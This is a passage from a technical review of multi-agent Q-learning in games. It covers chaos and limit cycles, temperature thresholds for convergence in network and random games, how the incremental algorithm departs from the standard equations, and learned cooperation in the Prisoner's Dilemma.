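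Hart and Mas-Colell's three-agent game is a simple case. The agents form a ring, and each gets 1 if its action differs from the next agent's and 0 otherwise. If the next agent plays heads with probability y, heads earns 1 − y and tails earns y, so an agent's log-odds u of playing heads follow

du/dt = 1 − 2y − Tu.

At every temperature T, the only quantal response equilibrium has all three agents playing heads half the time. Near this equilibrium, a deviation that all three share shrinks at rate T + 1/2. A deviation that travels round the ring grows at rate 1/4 − T, so it dies out only if T is above 1/4.

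Below that temperature, the deviation grows until the pull −Tu stops the growth, and the agents end up in a limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby paths approach. Just below T = 1/4, one trip round the loop takes about 14.5 units of time. The agents return to this loop after a small disturbance, whereas in Matching Pennies without exploration, the loop depends on where the agents start, and a small disturbance moves them permanently to a different one.

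In a chaotic system, the strategies also stay within bounds without settling, but nearby starting points separate exponentially. If the gap doubles every 10 units of time, a difference of one in a million grows to full size in about 200 units. Someone who knows the equations exactly still can't predict far ahead, because forecasting each extra 10 units requires starting values twice as precise.

Chaos in a differential equation needs at least three dimensions, which rules it out for two agents with two actions each but not for two agents playing rock-paper-scissors.

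### Rock-paper-scissors with altered ties

In 2002, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer found chaos in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a tie gives one agent a payoff of ε_X and the other ε_Y. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025), Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues count this among the first examples of chaos in evolutionary game theory. The agents in the 2002 study follow the replicator equation, so they neither explore nor forget.

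If one agent's gain from a tie is the other's loss, the game is zero-sum and the chaos is fairly orderly. Bielawski and colleagues point out that the agents stay at a constant Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Nash equilibrium and keep returning almost exactly to where they started. Each also earns its equilibrium reward on average, despite the chaos. Any exploration by both agents would end the chaos, because exploring learners always settle in zero-sum games of this kind.

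If the tie payoffs do not cancel, a little exploration may not be enough. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, use ties worth 0.01 and −0.05, values for which they report that the 2002 study found chaos. Near the equilibrium, where each agent plays every action a third of the time, the fastest-growing deviation changes at the rate |ε_X + ε_Y|/6 − T, so it dies out once T exceeds about 0.007. Even T = 0.01 is very little exploration, since an agent that values one action 0.1 above another chooses that action about 22,000 times as often.

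### Games with random payoffs

In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) studied how common such behaviour is by generating games at random. They drew every payoff from a normal distribution and kept each game fixed while the players learned. Their learning rule is a version of experience-weighted attraction, a model that economists developed to describe how people learn in games. Each player updates all its action values with expected rewards, using the same rule as Sato and Crutchfield's learners. In the limit of small steps, the strategies therefore follow the Q-learning dynamics at an effective temperature T equal to α times the softmax temperature.

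The other main parameter, Γ, measures how closely the players' interests align. With p players, the correlation between any two players' payoffs for the same outcome is Γ/(p − 1). At Γ = −1 the payoffs add up to zero, at Γ = 0 they are uncorrelated, and at Γ = p − 1 all players receive the same payoff.

Galla and Farmer studied the two-player case in 2013. According to Sanders and colleagues, players with short memories and strongly opposed interests settled at a unique rest point. Players with long memories went into limit cycles or chaos if their interests were less strongly opposed, and settled at one of many rest points if their interests agreed. A short memory means a large α and therefore a high temperature.

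Sanders and colleagues extended the study to more players. They measured temperature relative to the spread of rewards, dividing T by the standard deviation of an action's expected reward when everyone else plays at random. In simulations with three players, 20 actions each and Γ = −0.5, the players' strategies settled when the relative temperature was 2, followed a limit cycle at 0.76 and were chaotic at 0.74. At 0.2, the probability of a single action could vary over time by a factor of 10^20.

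Sanders and colleagues calculated that when players have very many actions and unrelated payoffs, learning settles at a unique rest point only if the relative temperature is above √(e(p − 1)), where e is about 2.718.

| Players | Relative temperature needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 16.4 |

In random games whose payoffs add up to zero, two players settle at any positive temperature, but with three or more, chaos persists up to some temperature above zero. The convergence theorem for zero-sum network games doesn't apply here, because each player's reward depends on the whole combination of the others' actions rather than on separate interactions with each of them.

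The simulations covered two players with 50 actions, three with 12, four with 6 and five with 4. For each setting with opposed or unrelated interests, Sanders and colleagues ran the learning from 500 random starting points for up to 500,000 steps. Every run settled at high temperatures and none did at the lowest ones. As they added players, the region where runs did not settle spread to higher temperatures. The calculated boundary of this region was close to the observed one for two players but too high for five, probably because the calculation assumes very many actions and the five players had only four each. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so a run that is still moving at the end may not be chaotic.

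Sanders and colleagues conclude that chaos is the norm in complicated games with many players, but this depends on measuring temperature relative to the spread of rewards. With more players, an agent's expected reward averages over more combinations of actions, so the differences between its own actions shrink. For ten actions and payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, the boundary in ordinary units of reward falls from T = 0.52 with two players to 0.23 with three. Agents with a fixed temperature would therefore be more likely to settle as players joined, but only because they would be choosing almost at random. The result is best read as a warning about large groups whose members still respond sharply to small differences in reward.

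### Why enough exploration always works

Raising the temperature far enough makes learners settle in any game. To see why, compare two sets of strategies, x and y. For each action of each agent, multiply the difference in its probability by the difference in its expected reward, and add up the results:

Σ_k Σ_i (x_ki − y_ki)(r_ki(x) − r_ki(y)).

A game is monotone if this sum is never positive, and strictly monotone if it is negative whenever x and y differ. In a monotone game, the actions that agents shift towards become, on balance, no more rewarding. Road traffic often works this way, since a road gets slower as more drivers choose it.

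The stag hunt does the opposite. If both hunters raise their probability of hunting stag from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected reward of stag rises by 1.2 and that of hare by only 0.2. Each hunter contributes 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2 to the sum, so the sum is 0.4.

In the entropy-modified game, which Q-learners implicitly play, each reward r_i becomes r_i − T ln x_i. This adds

−T_k Σ_i (x_ki − y_ki)(ln x_ki − ln y_ki)

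for each agent k. This term is negative whenever the agent's strategies differ, because a larger probability has a larger logarithm. In the example it equals −0.162T for each hunter, so the total becomes negative once T exceeds 1.23. Above T = 1.25 it is negative for every pair of different strategies in the stag hunt, and the modified game is strictly monotone.

A strictly monotone game can have only one equilibrium. At a quantal response equilibrium, all of an agent's actions have the same modified reward, r_i − T ln x_i. Between two such equilibria x and y, the modified rewards of all the agent's actions would therefore change by the same amount. Each agent's changes in probability add up to zero, so multiplying each action's change in modified reward by its change in probability and summing over all actions and agents would give zero. Strict monotonicity allows this only if x and y are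 the same.

The learners also reach this equilibrium. If p is the equilibrium, the total Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ_k D(p_k‖x_k) changes at a rate equal to the modified sum for x and p. This sum is negative until the agents reach p, so the divergence keeps falling. In zero-sum network games, the original sum is zero when the agents' payoffs are suitably weighted, so any positive temperature is enough in these games.

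Strict monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary. The stag hunt already has a single rest point above T = 0.73, well below 1.25.

### A threshold for any game

Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, turned this argument into a general guarantee. In a game with N agents, the Q-learning dynamics converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium if every agent's temperature satisfies

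T_k > δ(N − 1).

The influence bound δ is the most that one agent can change another agent's reward for a given action by switching its own action. In the stag hunt, a partner's switch changes the reward for stag by 6 and the reward for hare by 1, so δ = 6. With two agents, the theorem guarantees convergence when T is greater than 6.

| Game | δ | Agents | Guaranteed above | Actual requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
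| Stag hunt | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.73 for a single rest point |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 2 | 4 | Any positive temperature |
| Three-agent ring | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, ties 0.01 and −0.05 | 2 | 2 | 2 | About 0.007, near the equilibrium |

The guarantee is very cautious in all four games. At T = 6, the hunters choose almost at random, hunting stag 52.6% of the time and earning 2.86 each. At T = 0.8, there is also only one rest point, but they earn 5.76 each. The theorem is useful because it covers every game, including those that nobody has analysed individually. But δ measures only how much agents affect each other, not whether their interests agree or conflict.

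### Who affects whom

The factor N − 1 includes all the other agents, but in a network game only an agent's neighbours affect it. In 2024, Hussain and colleagues proved that it is enough for each agent's temperature to exceed its own influence bound times its number of neighbours. They also found conditions that depend on how closely the agents' interests agree.

Leonte and colleagues give such a condition for networks in which all linked pairs play the same two-player game:

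T_k > δ_I · ρ(G).

δ_I is the spectral norm of the matrix that lists two neighbours' combined reward for each pair of actions. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. In rock-paper-scissors with altered ties, the combined reward is ε_X + ε_Y for a tie and zero otherwise, so δ_I = |ε_X + ε_Y|. If a tie is worth 0.01 to one player and −0.05 to the other, δ_I is 0.04.

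The other factor depends only on the network. G is a matrix with a 1 for each pair of linked agents and a 0 for each unlinked pair, and ρ(G) is its largest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue lies between the average and the largest number of neighbours an agent has.

| Network | ρ(G) | With 15 agents | With 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Star | √(N − 1) | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| Everyone linked | N − 1 | 14 | 99 |

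Agents in a ring therefore don't need to explore more as the ring grows. Hussain and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where the temperature that learners needed stayed constant in rings but rose in proportion to the number of agents when every agent was linked to every other.

For two agents playing the altered rock-paper-scissors, ρ(G) = 1 and the condition is T > 0.04, while the influence bound gives T > 2. The 2024 paper has an extra factor of ½, which lowers the threshold to 0.02. Leonte and colleagues lose this factor because their proof splits each link into two halves and bounds them separately, but a more direct bound keeps it.

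One should remove irrelevant constants from the payoffs before calculating δ_I. Matching Pennies with rewards of 1 and 0 has a combined reward of 1 for every pair of actions, which gives δ_I = 2. Subtracting ½ from every reward reduces δ_I to zero, so the condition correctly allows any positive temperature.

### Random networks

Leonte and colleagues apply their condition to networks in which each pair of agents has a link with probability q, independently of the others. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε,

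ρ(G) ≤ (N − 1)q + √(2(N − 1)q(1 − q) ln(2N/ε)) + (2/3) ln(2N/ε).

The first term is the average number of neighbours. If that average stays fixed, the bound grows only slowly with the size of the network. With an average of 5 neighbours and ε = 0.05, the bound rises from about 19 for 100 agents to 25 for 10,000.

Their main theorem requires only that T exceed this bound on ρ(G), omitting δ_I. This can't be right in general, because multiplying every payoff by 100 multiplies the critical temperatures by 100 but leaves the network unchanged. With the stag hunt's rewards multiplied by 100, two linked hunters have three rest points at any temperature below about 73, but the printed condition implies that they have only one at T = 10. The lemma behind the theorem includes δ_I, as does its proof, so the correct condition is that T exceed δ_I times the bound. Their theorem for networks made of communities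 has the same omission.

In simulations, Leonte and colleagues used rock-paper-scissors with ties worth 0.5 and −0.3, for which δ_I = 0.2. With 5% of the possible links present, the learners settled at temperatures below 2 even with over 150 agents. With 75% of the links, they could fail to settle with as few as 25 agents. Each agent has about 18 neighbours in the 25-agent network, compared with about 7 in the 150-agent one. In networks with several communities, agents in the sparser communities settled at lower temperatures, which suggests that they could explore less than the others and still settle.

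The step size probably caused some of these failures. For the 25 agents, a linear approximation near the equilibrium puts the boundary at about T = 2.7 with the simulations' step size of α = 0.1, and at about 0.6 with very small steps. For 150 agents with 5% of the links, the corresponding figures are 1.3 and 0.3. Density matters in both cases, but the boundary temperatures in the simulations differ from those of the differential equation.

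### What convergence costs

Exploration stabilises learning by making agents less responsive to their rewards, so they also choose worse actions more often. In 2024, Hussain and colleagues calculated the loss exactly. At a quantal response equilibrium, the most an agent could gain by changing its strategy alone is

T(ln x_max − Σ_i x_i ln x_i),

where x_max is the probability of its most frequent action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 1, this is the 0.28 that an agent would gain by always defecting.

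One method uses the formula to reduce exploration where it lowers payoffs most. A central controller starts with temperatures high enough for learning to converge, then finds the agent with the largest possible gain. It lowers that agent's temperature, lets all the agents settle again, and repeats this until learning no longer converges. The agents then keep the last equilibrium they reached. In tests on 500 random games with 15 agents in a ring, this generally brought play closer to a Nash equilibrium. The agents still learn independently, but the controller has to monitor them all and set their temperatures.

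Settling can also lower the agents' total reward. In the three-agent ring, each agent succeeds half the time at equilibrium, so the total is 1.5 per round. With only two actions, at least one agent must match the next, so at most two can succeed at once. On the limit cycle, the agents spend much of their time near states where two succeed, and their average total is above 1.5 and approaches 2 as the temperature T falls towards zero. Raising T above 1/4 would make the agents predictable but reduce their total reward by up to a quarter.

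Hussain and colleagues proved in 2023 that this can happen more widely, in network games where the agents' average regret vanishes and their strategies, averaged over time, approach an equilibrium. The total reward, averaged over time, is then at least as high as at that equilibrium. An agent with no average regret earns at least what it would have earned by always playing its own average strategy. Because rewards in a network game come from separate interactions between pairs of agents, that amount depends only on the others' average strategies. The average strategies form the equilibrium, so the agent earns at least its equilibrium reward.

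According to the paper, one agent might still lose out consistently, because the theorem covers only the total across agents. But this reasoning applies to each agent separately, so this concern matters only if some agents have lasting regret that others offset.

Q-learners that keep exploring generally have some lasting regret, so the theorem mainly concerns agents that do not explore, such as those that follow the replicator equation. For Q-learners, the evidence comes from simulations. Hussain and colleagues generated 35 random games with five actions per agent, for groups of five and seven agents. As the temperature rose and learning became more stable, the total reward usually fell. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an exception, because both agents earn more at higher temperatures.

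### Very large populations

A model of a thousand individual agents would need thousands of equations. Mean-field models avoid this by assuming the population is so large that no single agent affects the average. Each agent then responds to the average behaviour, and the luck of individual encounters cancels out. Researchers only need to track how action values or strategies are distributed across the population.

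Bielawski and colleagues studied a population that repeatedly chooses between two roads. When a share f of the population takes the first road, travel time is proportional to (1 − b)f on that road and b(1 − f) on the second, where b is between 0 and 1. The travel times are equal when f = b. After each round, an agent's log-odds of taking the first road fall by a(f − b), where a is its learning rate. This rule, called multiplicative weights, involves no forgetting. Different types of agents can have different learning rates.

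If all types learn slowly, the population settles at f = b. If all learn fast, too many agents leave the crowded road at once and crowd the other one. Bielawski and colleagues prove that when b is not 1/2 and learning is fast enough, the dynamics are chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke. This means there are uncountably many starting points from which any two paths come arbitrarily close and then move apart again, infinitely often.

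The average of f over time is still b, because the log-odds stay within bounds only if the pushes a(f − b) cancel out. The average cost per traveller, however, is proportional to

b(1 − b) + (f − b)²,

so every fluctuation adds to it. With b = 0.3, a population that alternates between f = 0.1 and f = 0.5 pays 19% more than at equilibrium. The 2023 theorem doesn't apply, because agents that keep taking large steps can have lasting regret. Whether instability helps or harms the agents therefore depends on the game and on how they learn.

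A large population may also contain agents with very different starting beliefs. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, show that these differences disappear when agents use smooth regret matching. Under this rule, each agent tracks its average regret for not having played each action and applies softmax to these averages. Their model is a network of several populations, whose members meet random members of neighbouring populations.

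All members of a population face the same average opponents. The difference in regret between two actions equals the difference in their rewards, so it is the same for every member in each round. After t rounds, an initial difference between two members has a weight of 1/t, so the variance within the population falls as 1/t². Each population then behaves like a single Q-learner that adapts more and more slowly. Hu and colleagues use this to prove that the populations reach the unique quantal response equilibrium in zero-sum network games, and a connected set of such equilibria in potential games.

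This simplification depends on the learning rule. With multiplicative weights, two agents with the same learning rate keep their initial difference in log-odds forever, even while their population is chaotic. Hu and colleagues state that differences also generally persist among Q-learners. This does not follow from the Q-learning dynamics alone, because if two agents face the same rewards and update all their values, their differences shrink in proportion to exp(−αt). A likely reason for the persistence is that Q-learners normally update only the value of the action they have just played, so two members of the same population can hold estimates from different times.

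## Where the equations and the algorithm part ways

Most of the results so far on rest points, critical temperatures and cycles concern the Q-learning dynamics, in which an agent updates all its action values at the same rate. Incremental Q-learning, the original algorithm, updates only the value of the action just played. This can make a large difference, even in a game as simple as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

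### Values that move at different speeds

An incremental Q-learner changes Q_i only in the rounds in which it plays action i, which happens with probability x_i. If the discount factor γ is zero, the average change per round is

α x_i (r_i − Q_i).

The derivation of the equations for strategies used α(r_i − Q_i), without the factor x_i. In the equations, with α = 0.01, every action's value moves halfway to its expected reward in 69 rounds. An incremental learner takes about 77 rounds to do this for an action it plays 90% of the time and about 6,900 for one it plays 1% of the time.

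The factor does not change the rest points. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so the average change is still zero only if Q_i = r_i. The rest points are therefore the same quantal response equilibria, in which each agent plays the softmax of its expected rewards against the others. But the factor can change whether the learners reach them. In Matching Pennies, both actions are equally likely at the rest point, so nearby learners behave as the equations predict, but at half the speed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 1, agents at the rest point cooperate 22.7% of the time, so the value of defecting moves 3.4 times as fast as the value of cooperating.

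The absolute size of the values also matters in the algorithm. In the equations, an agent with values of 101 and 100 behaves like one with values of 1 and 0. But suppose each agent runs the algorithm with α = 0.01 and γ = 0, plays its preferred action once, and receives a reward of 1. The value of 101 falls to 100, which erases that agent's preference, while the value of 1 doesn't change. The strategies alone therefore aren't enough to describe the algorithm, and a model of two agents with two actions each has to track four values instead of two probabilities.

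According to Goll and colleagues, Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls traced the discrepancy to these update frequencies in 2010, but several later papers still don't mention it. Goll and colleagues include Kianercy and Galstyan's work among those papers, which seems a little unfair because the agents in that model sample all their actions before each update.

### Larger steps for rare actions

One response is to change the algorithm so that it fits the equations. Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, divide the step by the probability of the action just played:

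Q_i ← Q_i + (α/x_i)(r − Q_i).

An action played a tenth as often gets steps ten times as large, so the average change is x_i × (α/x_i)(r_i − Q_i) = α(r_i − Q_i). The agent needs no extra information, since it has already calculated x_i to choose an action.

Leslie and Collins proved that two learners of this kind converge to a quantal response equilibrium with probability 1 in zero-sum games and in games where both always receive the same reward. According to *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), this result requires the learning rate α to shrink over time, slowly enough for its sum to be infinite, and the values to stay bounded. The paper also notes that the unadjusted rule has no such guarantee, even in zero-sum games.

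The condition that values stay bounded is needed because the step α/x_i can exceed 1. With α = 0.01, an action played once in a thousand rounds gets a step of 10. If its value is 0 and it earns 3, the new value is 30, ten times the reward. Capping the step at 1 prevents this. The cap interferes with equal updating only while α is larger than some action's probability. Since α shrinks and the temperature stays fixed, α eventually falls below every action's probability and the cap no longer applies.

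Equal updating alone does not make learning converge in every game. Leslie's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement learning in games* (2004), reports that individual Q-learning fails to converge in a two-player game that Lloyd Shapley constructed in 1964, in which fictitious play can also fail. A version in which the players learn at very different speeds does converge in that game.

Kaisers and Tuyls's frequency-adjusted Q-learning uses a more cautious rule:

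Q_i ← Q_i + α min(β/x_i, 1)(r + γ max_j Q_j − Q_i).

The extra parameter β is between 0 and 1, and the step never exceeds α. Multiplying the step by x_i gives an average rate of α min(β, x_i). All actions with a probability of at least β are therefore updated at the rate αβ, while less probable actions are still updated at the rate αx_i, as in incremental Q-learning. A small β extends equal updating to rarer actions but slows learning. With α and β both at 0.01 and T = 1, one unit of time in the equations takes 10,000 rounds instead of 100.

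In both methods, rare actions get larger steps than common ones, which makes their values noisier. With individual Q-learning at a constant α of 0.001, an action played 1% of the time gets a step of 0.1. The standard deviation of its value is then 23% of the rewards' standard deviation, compared with about 2% for an action the agent plays almost always.

Kaisers and Tuyls argued that their version learns more smoothly and gives better results. That is a good reason for a designer to use it, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how incremental Q-learners behave.

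### Learning in batches

In 2019, Wolfram Barfuss, Jonathan Donges and Jürgen Kurths instead had agents keep their strategies fixed for a batch of K rounds. For each action it played in the batch, an agent averages the differences between the rewards, including any future term, and the action's current value. It then moves that value by α times the average. Each action played gets one update per batch, however often the agent played it.

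As K grows, luck averages out and every action appears in every batch. A two-action agent's log-odds u = ln(x_1/x_2) then follow

u ← (1 − α)u + α(r_1 − r_2)/T.

The agent moves its log-odds a fraction α of the way toward those of the softmax of its current expected rewards. For small α, this again gives the Q-learning dynamics. The discount factor drops out, as it does in those dynamics.

With K = 1, the method is ordinary incremental Q-learning. An action with probability p appears at least once in a batch with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so K must be much larger than 1/p for the rarest action that matters. Goll and colleagues report that Barfuss found good agreement between the equations and simulations for batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not for smaller ones.

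The table compares the methods for an agent that plays one action 99.9% of the time and another 0.1% of the time.

| Method | Average speed of the rare action's value, relative to the common one's |
|---|---|
| Q-learning dynamics | 1 |
| Individual Q-learning, α = 0.001 or less | 1 |
| Batches of 1,000 rounds | 0.63 |
| Frequency-adjusted Q-learning, β = 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Incremental Q-learning | 0.001 |

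With batches, halving the error in a value takes 69,000 rounds at α = 0.01 and K = 1,000. The agents can use a larger α because averages are less noisy than single rewards, but they must all keep their strategies fixed during the same rounds, which requires a common clock. Rudd-Jones and colleagues add that making learning algorithms deterministic in this way greatly reduces their performance and makes them harder to scale to large problems.

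### Correcting the model instead

Goll and colleagues keep the algorithm and change the equations. In their model, each value moves by its average change in one round of incremental Q-learning:

Q_i ← Q_i + α x_i (r_i + γ max_j Q_j − Q_i).

Shuyue Hu and co-authors had made a similar correction for large populations in 2022, but only for a discount factor of γ = 0. Goll and colleagues also cover nonzero discount factors, which matters a great deal.

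In a test of the model on the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, both agents had T = 1, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.8. The standard equations predict that the agents settle at 22.7% cooperation within a few hundred rounds, wherever they start.

The simulated learners behaved differently. In one run, they started with cooperation probabilities of 50% and 48%, soon reached a lopsided state in which one agent almost always defected, and began to oscillate after about 70,000 rounds. In another run, they started at 90% and 70% and appeared to converge on mutual cooperation for about two million rounds, then fell into the lopsided state, and finally oscillated without end. The timing varies from run to run. The corrected model reproduces the sequence and the rough timescales, but not the exact timing.

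### Why the cooperation lasts so long

While both agents cooperate, the value of cooperating approaches 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. Defecting against a cooperating partner would earn 5, so the accurate value of defecting is 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. But an agent learns this only by defecting, which it has rarely done since the early rounds, when all its values were low.

Suppose the agent's value for defecting is stuck at 2.5. At T = 1, the agent then defects about once in 270,000 rounds. Each defection raises the value by 0.01 × (17 − 2.5), or about 0.15, which makes the next defection about 16% more likely. The waits between defections get shorter and add up to about two million rounds. If the value were stuck at 1.5, the total wait would be more than twice as long, so small differences in the first few hundred rounds can change the length of the spell by millions of rounds.

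Goll and colleagues call such a phase metastable because it lasts a long time but is not an equilibrium. The false cooperation of epsilon-greedy learners also depends on outdated values, but if the learners are identical, they can stay near it permanently.

The discount factor prolongs the spell of cooperation by raising the value of the action the agent keeps playing. With γ = 0, the value of cooperating would approach only 3. Even an agent that valued defecting at −1.1, the lowest starting value in these runs, would defect about once every 60 rounds. After roughly 1,200 rounds, it would discover that defecting has a higher payoff.

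Two agents that start with exactly the same values stay identical in the model. If both start at 90% cooperation, they cooperate for tens of millions of rounds and then settle at 22.7% cooperation. Goll and colleagues give the length of this period as both 40 million and four billion rounds. Running the model gives about 38 million, so the smaller figure is right. Real learners soon diverge because they receive different rewards by chance.

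Higher starting values prevent the spells of cooperation. The highest value an action can have is 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25. If all values start around that level, every reward lowers the value of the action just played. The agent then switches to its other action, so it keeps updating both. Goll and colleagues saw no long spells of cooperation from such starts, although the learners still ended up oscillating.

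Agents can cooperate for a long time without having learned to protect cooperation. Suppose a player who always defects replaces one agent in the example. The other agent's value for cooperating falls by only 0.2% per round, because the update adds 0.8 times that same high value to each reward of 0. That value takes about 900 rounds to fall from 15 to 2.5, and the defector earns 5 in most of them.

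A researcher who plots only the strategies during such a phase sees two flat lines and might conclude that the learners have converged. Goll and colleagues recommend looking at all the action values, since one of them may still be drifting.

### The lopsided state and the oscillations

In the run that started near 50% cooperation, all values were close to zero at first. Defecting earned more, so its value rose faster and both agents cooperated less and less. Agent 2 cooperated slightly less at the start and was the first to almost stop cooperating. Against a partner that always defects, agent 1's values settle at 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so it cooperates 27% of the time.

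Agent 2 benefits from that cooperation. With accurate values, about 9.1 for cooperating and 10.4 for defecting, it would also cooperate fairly often. But it updates its value for defecting in almost every round and its value for cooperating almost never. Until the value for cooperating catches up, agent 2 earns about 2.1 per round and agent 1 only 0.7, compared with 1.6 each at the equilibrium.

Agent 2's value for cooperating eventually catches up, and it starts to cooperate more. This raises agent 1's rewards for both actions. Agent 1 mostly defects, so its value for defecting rises first, and its cooperation drops to almost nothing. Agent 2's rewards then fall. Its value for defecting drops quickly while its value for cooperating lags behind, so it cooperates even more. The agents have now swapped roles, and the same process repeats, but faster.

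A high discount factor γ makes this worse because it magnifies changes that affect both actions. If a partner's probability of cooperating rises by 10 percentage points, the expected reward rises by 0.3 for cooperating and 0.4 for defecting. With γ = 0.8, the settled values rise by 1.9 and 2.0. The difference between them should change by only 0.1, but it temporarily grows by much more if the value of defecting rises first. When agents update both values equally, the common part of the change cancels at every moment, so γ has no effect in the standard equations.

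Near the rest point, one can calculate whether such disturbances die out. At T = 1, a difference between the two agents grows at the rate

α(0.386γ − 0.289)

per round, while the agents swing in opposite directions. The rate is negative for a small γ and becomes positive at about γ = 0.75, the threshold that Goll and colleagues report. Just above it, one swing back and forth takes about 3,300 rounds when α = 0.01. The rest point is still there, at 22.7% cooperation, but the agents now approach a closed loop around it. This change is called a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. Above about γ = 0.95, a small difference between the agents grows without oscillating.

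The threshold depends on the temperature, and the same calculation gives the following values.

| Temperature | Rest point unstable above |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | γ = 0.88 |
| 0.3 | γ = 0.64 |
| 0.5 | γ = 0.45 |
| 1 | γ = 0.75 |
| 2 | Stable for every γ |

More exploration therefore does not always stabilise learning. At T = 2, agents play the two actions at fairly similar rates, so neither value lags much. At T = 0.2, the value of cooperating lags a lot, but the agents cooperate so rarely that a small change in their values hardly affects their behaviour. The oscillations are strongest when agents still respond to each other but update the values of their two actions at very different rates.

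In Goll and colleagues' tests with γ = 0, the corrected model always returned to the equilibrium, and so did the simulated learners, apart from random fluctuations. Researchers who leave out the future term therefore avoid the problem in this game. But Goll and colleagues expect similar problems even without that term in games with more players, such as those in which a group pays for a public good.

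### Jumps caused by chance

Goll and colleagues' model still replaces random rewards with their averages. If a game has several stable rest points, learners in the model stay at whichever one they reach, but with random rewards, a run of luck can move them to another.

Geng and colleagues studied such jumps in a stag hunt where learners updated after each batch of B plays. Hunting stag together pays 4 and hunting it alone pays 0. Hunting hare pays 2 if the partner hunts stag and 1 otherwise. An epsilon-greedy learner, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, played against itself and initially preferred hare. In sets of 100 runs, learners with small batches soon moved to stag, while those with large batches stayed with hare.

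A hare hunter tries stag in 5% of its plays. One time in twenty, the partner tries stag too and both get 4; otherwise the hare hunter gets nothing. In a small batch, one such coincidence can raise the average reward for stag far above its true value of 0.2, while in a large batch it has less effect because more failures are averaged in. The random part of the updates shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the batch size, so making batches four times as large halves it.

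The effect on the frequency of jumps is much stronger. For large batches and rare exploration, Geng and colleagues find that the rates depend on B roughly as follows:

- from hare to stag, exp(−B/(16α));
- from stag to hare, exp(−4B/α).

At α = 0.1, adding ten plays to each batch makes a jump from hare to stag about 500 times rarer. A smaller learning rate has the same effect as a larger batch, because only B/α matters. The equations are derived in the limit of small steps, where these jumps practically disappear.

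Jumps away from stag are far rarer still, so the learners spend nearly all their time hunting stag in the long run. Geng and colleagues prove that long-run play favours cooperation whenever stag is risk-dominant, and their formulas imply that it also does so in some games where stag is not risk-dominant. In the hunt for the small stag described earlier, the rates are exp(−B/(4α)) for leaving hare and exp(−B/α) for leaving stag. A period of high temperature moves learners in that game to hare, whereas chance mostly moves them to stag. This is because the reward for stag varies between 0 and 4 and that for hare only between 2 and 3, so luck distorts the learners' estimate of stag's value more.

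These rates are for epsilon-greedy learners. Softmax learners should also jump, but at different rates, because a softmax agent tries the worse action less often the further that action's value falls below the better one's. In this experiment, the learner and its partner also used the same values, so they always switched together. Two learners with separate values might jump more or less often.

### Which results hold for which learner

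| Learner | Known results on convergence |
|---|---|
| Q-learning dynamics | Converge in potential games, zero-sum network games and games between two agents with two actions each, and in any game at a high enough temperature |
| Individual Q-learning with shrinking steps | Converges in two-player zero-sum games and two-player games with identical rewards, if the values stay bounded |
| Frequency-adjusted Q-learning with small steps | Approximately follows the dynamics while every action has a probability of at least β |
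| Batch Q-learning | Approximately follows the dynamics if the batches are large enough to include every action |
| Incremental Q-learning | No general guarantee, even in two-player zero-sum games; in the Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 1, the equilibrium is unstable above γ = 0.75 |

With a constant learning rate, the simulated versions settle only approximately, since random rewards keep moving their values.

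Results about where the rest points are apply to all these learners, because a learner can be at rest only when its action values are accurate. In the stag hunt, for example, the hare-leaning rest point vanishes above T = 0.73 even for incremental Q-learners. Results about stability, speed or which starting points lead to each equilibrium may not hold for incremental learners, so they have to be checked with a model that tracks every action value, or in simulations long enough for the value of the rarest action to become accurate.

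## Learners that remember: cooperation and pricing

The Q-learners described so far can't respond to what a partner has just done. When they mostly cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they do so because their value estimates are outdated. An agent that also observes the last round can learn to punish or forgive, so its partner may benefit from cooperating.

### The last round as a state

In a game with several states, an agent keeps a value Q(s, i) for each action i in each state s. When it plays i in state s, receives r and arrives in state s′, it updates only that value:

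Q(s, i) ← Q(s, i) + α[r + γ max_j Q(s′, j) − Q(s, i)]

Unlike in a one-state game, the action affects which state comes next, so the future term can favour one action over another.

The state can be what both agents did in the last round, even if the payoffs never change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives each agent four states and eight Q-values. An agent that plays the highest-valued action in each state follows one of 16 rules, including these four.

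| Rule | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the agent defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Grim | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

### Which habits can last

Geng and colleagues worked out which of these rules two epsilon-greedy learners can settle on in the repeated donation game with cost c and benefit b. Suppose both agents follow a rule and have accurate values. If the action the rule prescribes has the strictly highest value in every state, the rule is stable when learning steps are small. When exploration is rare, only the first three rules in the table can meet this condition.

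Always defecting passes for every γ. If the partner defects whatever happens, cooperating costs c and brings nothing back.

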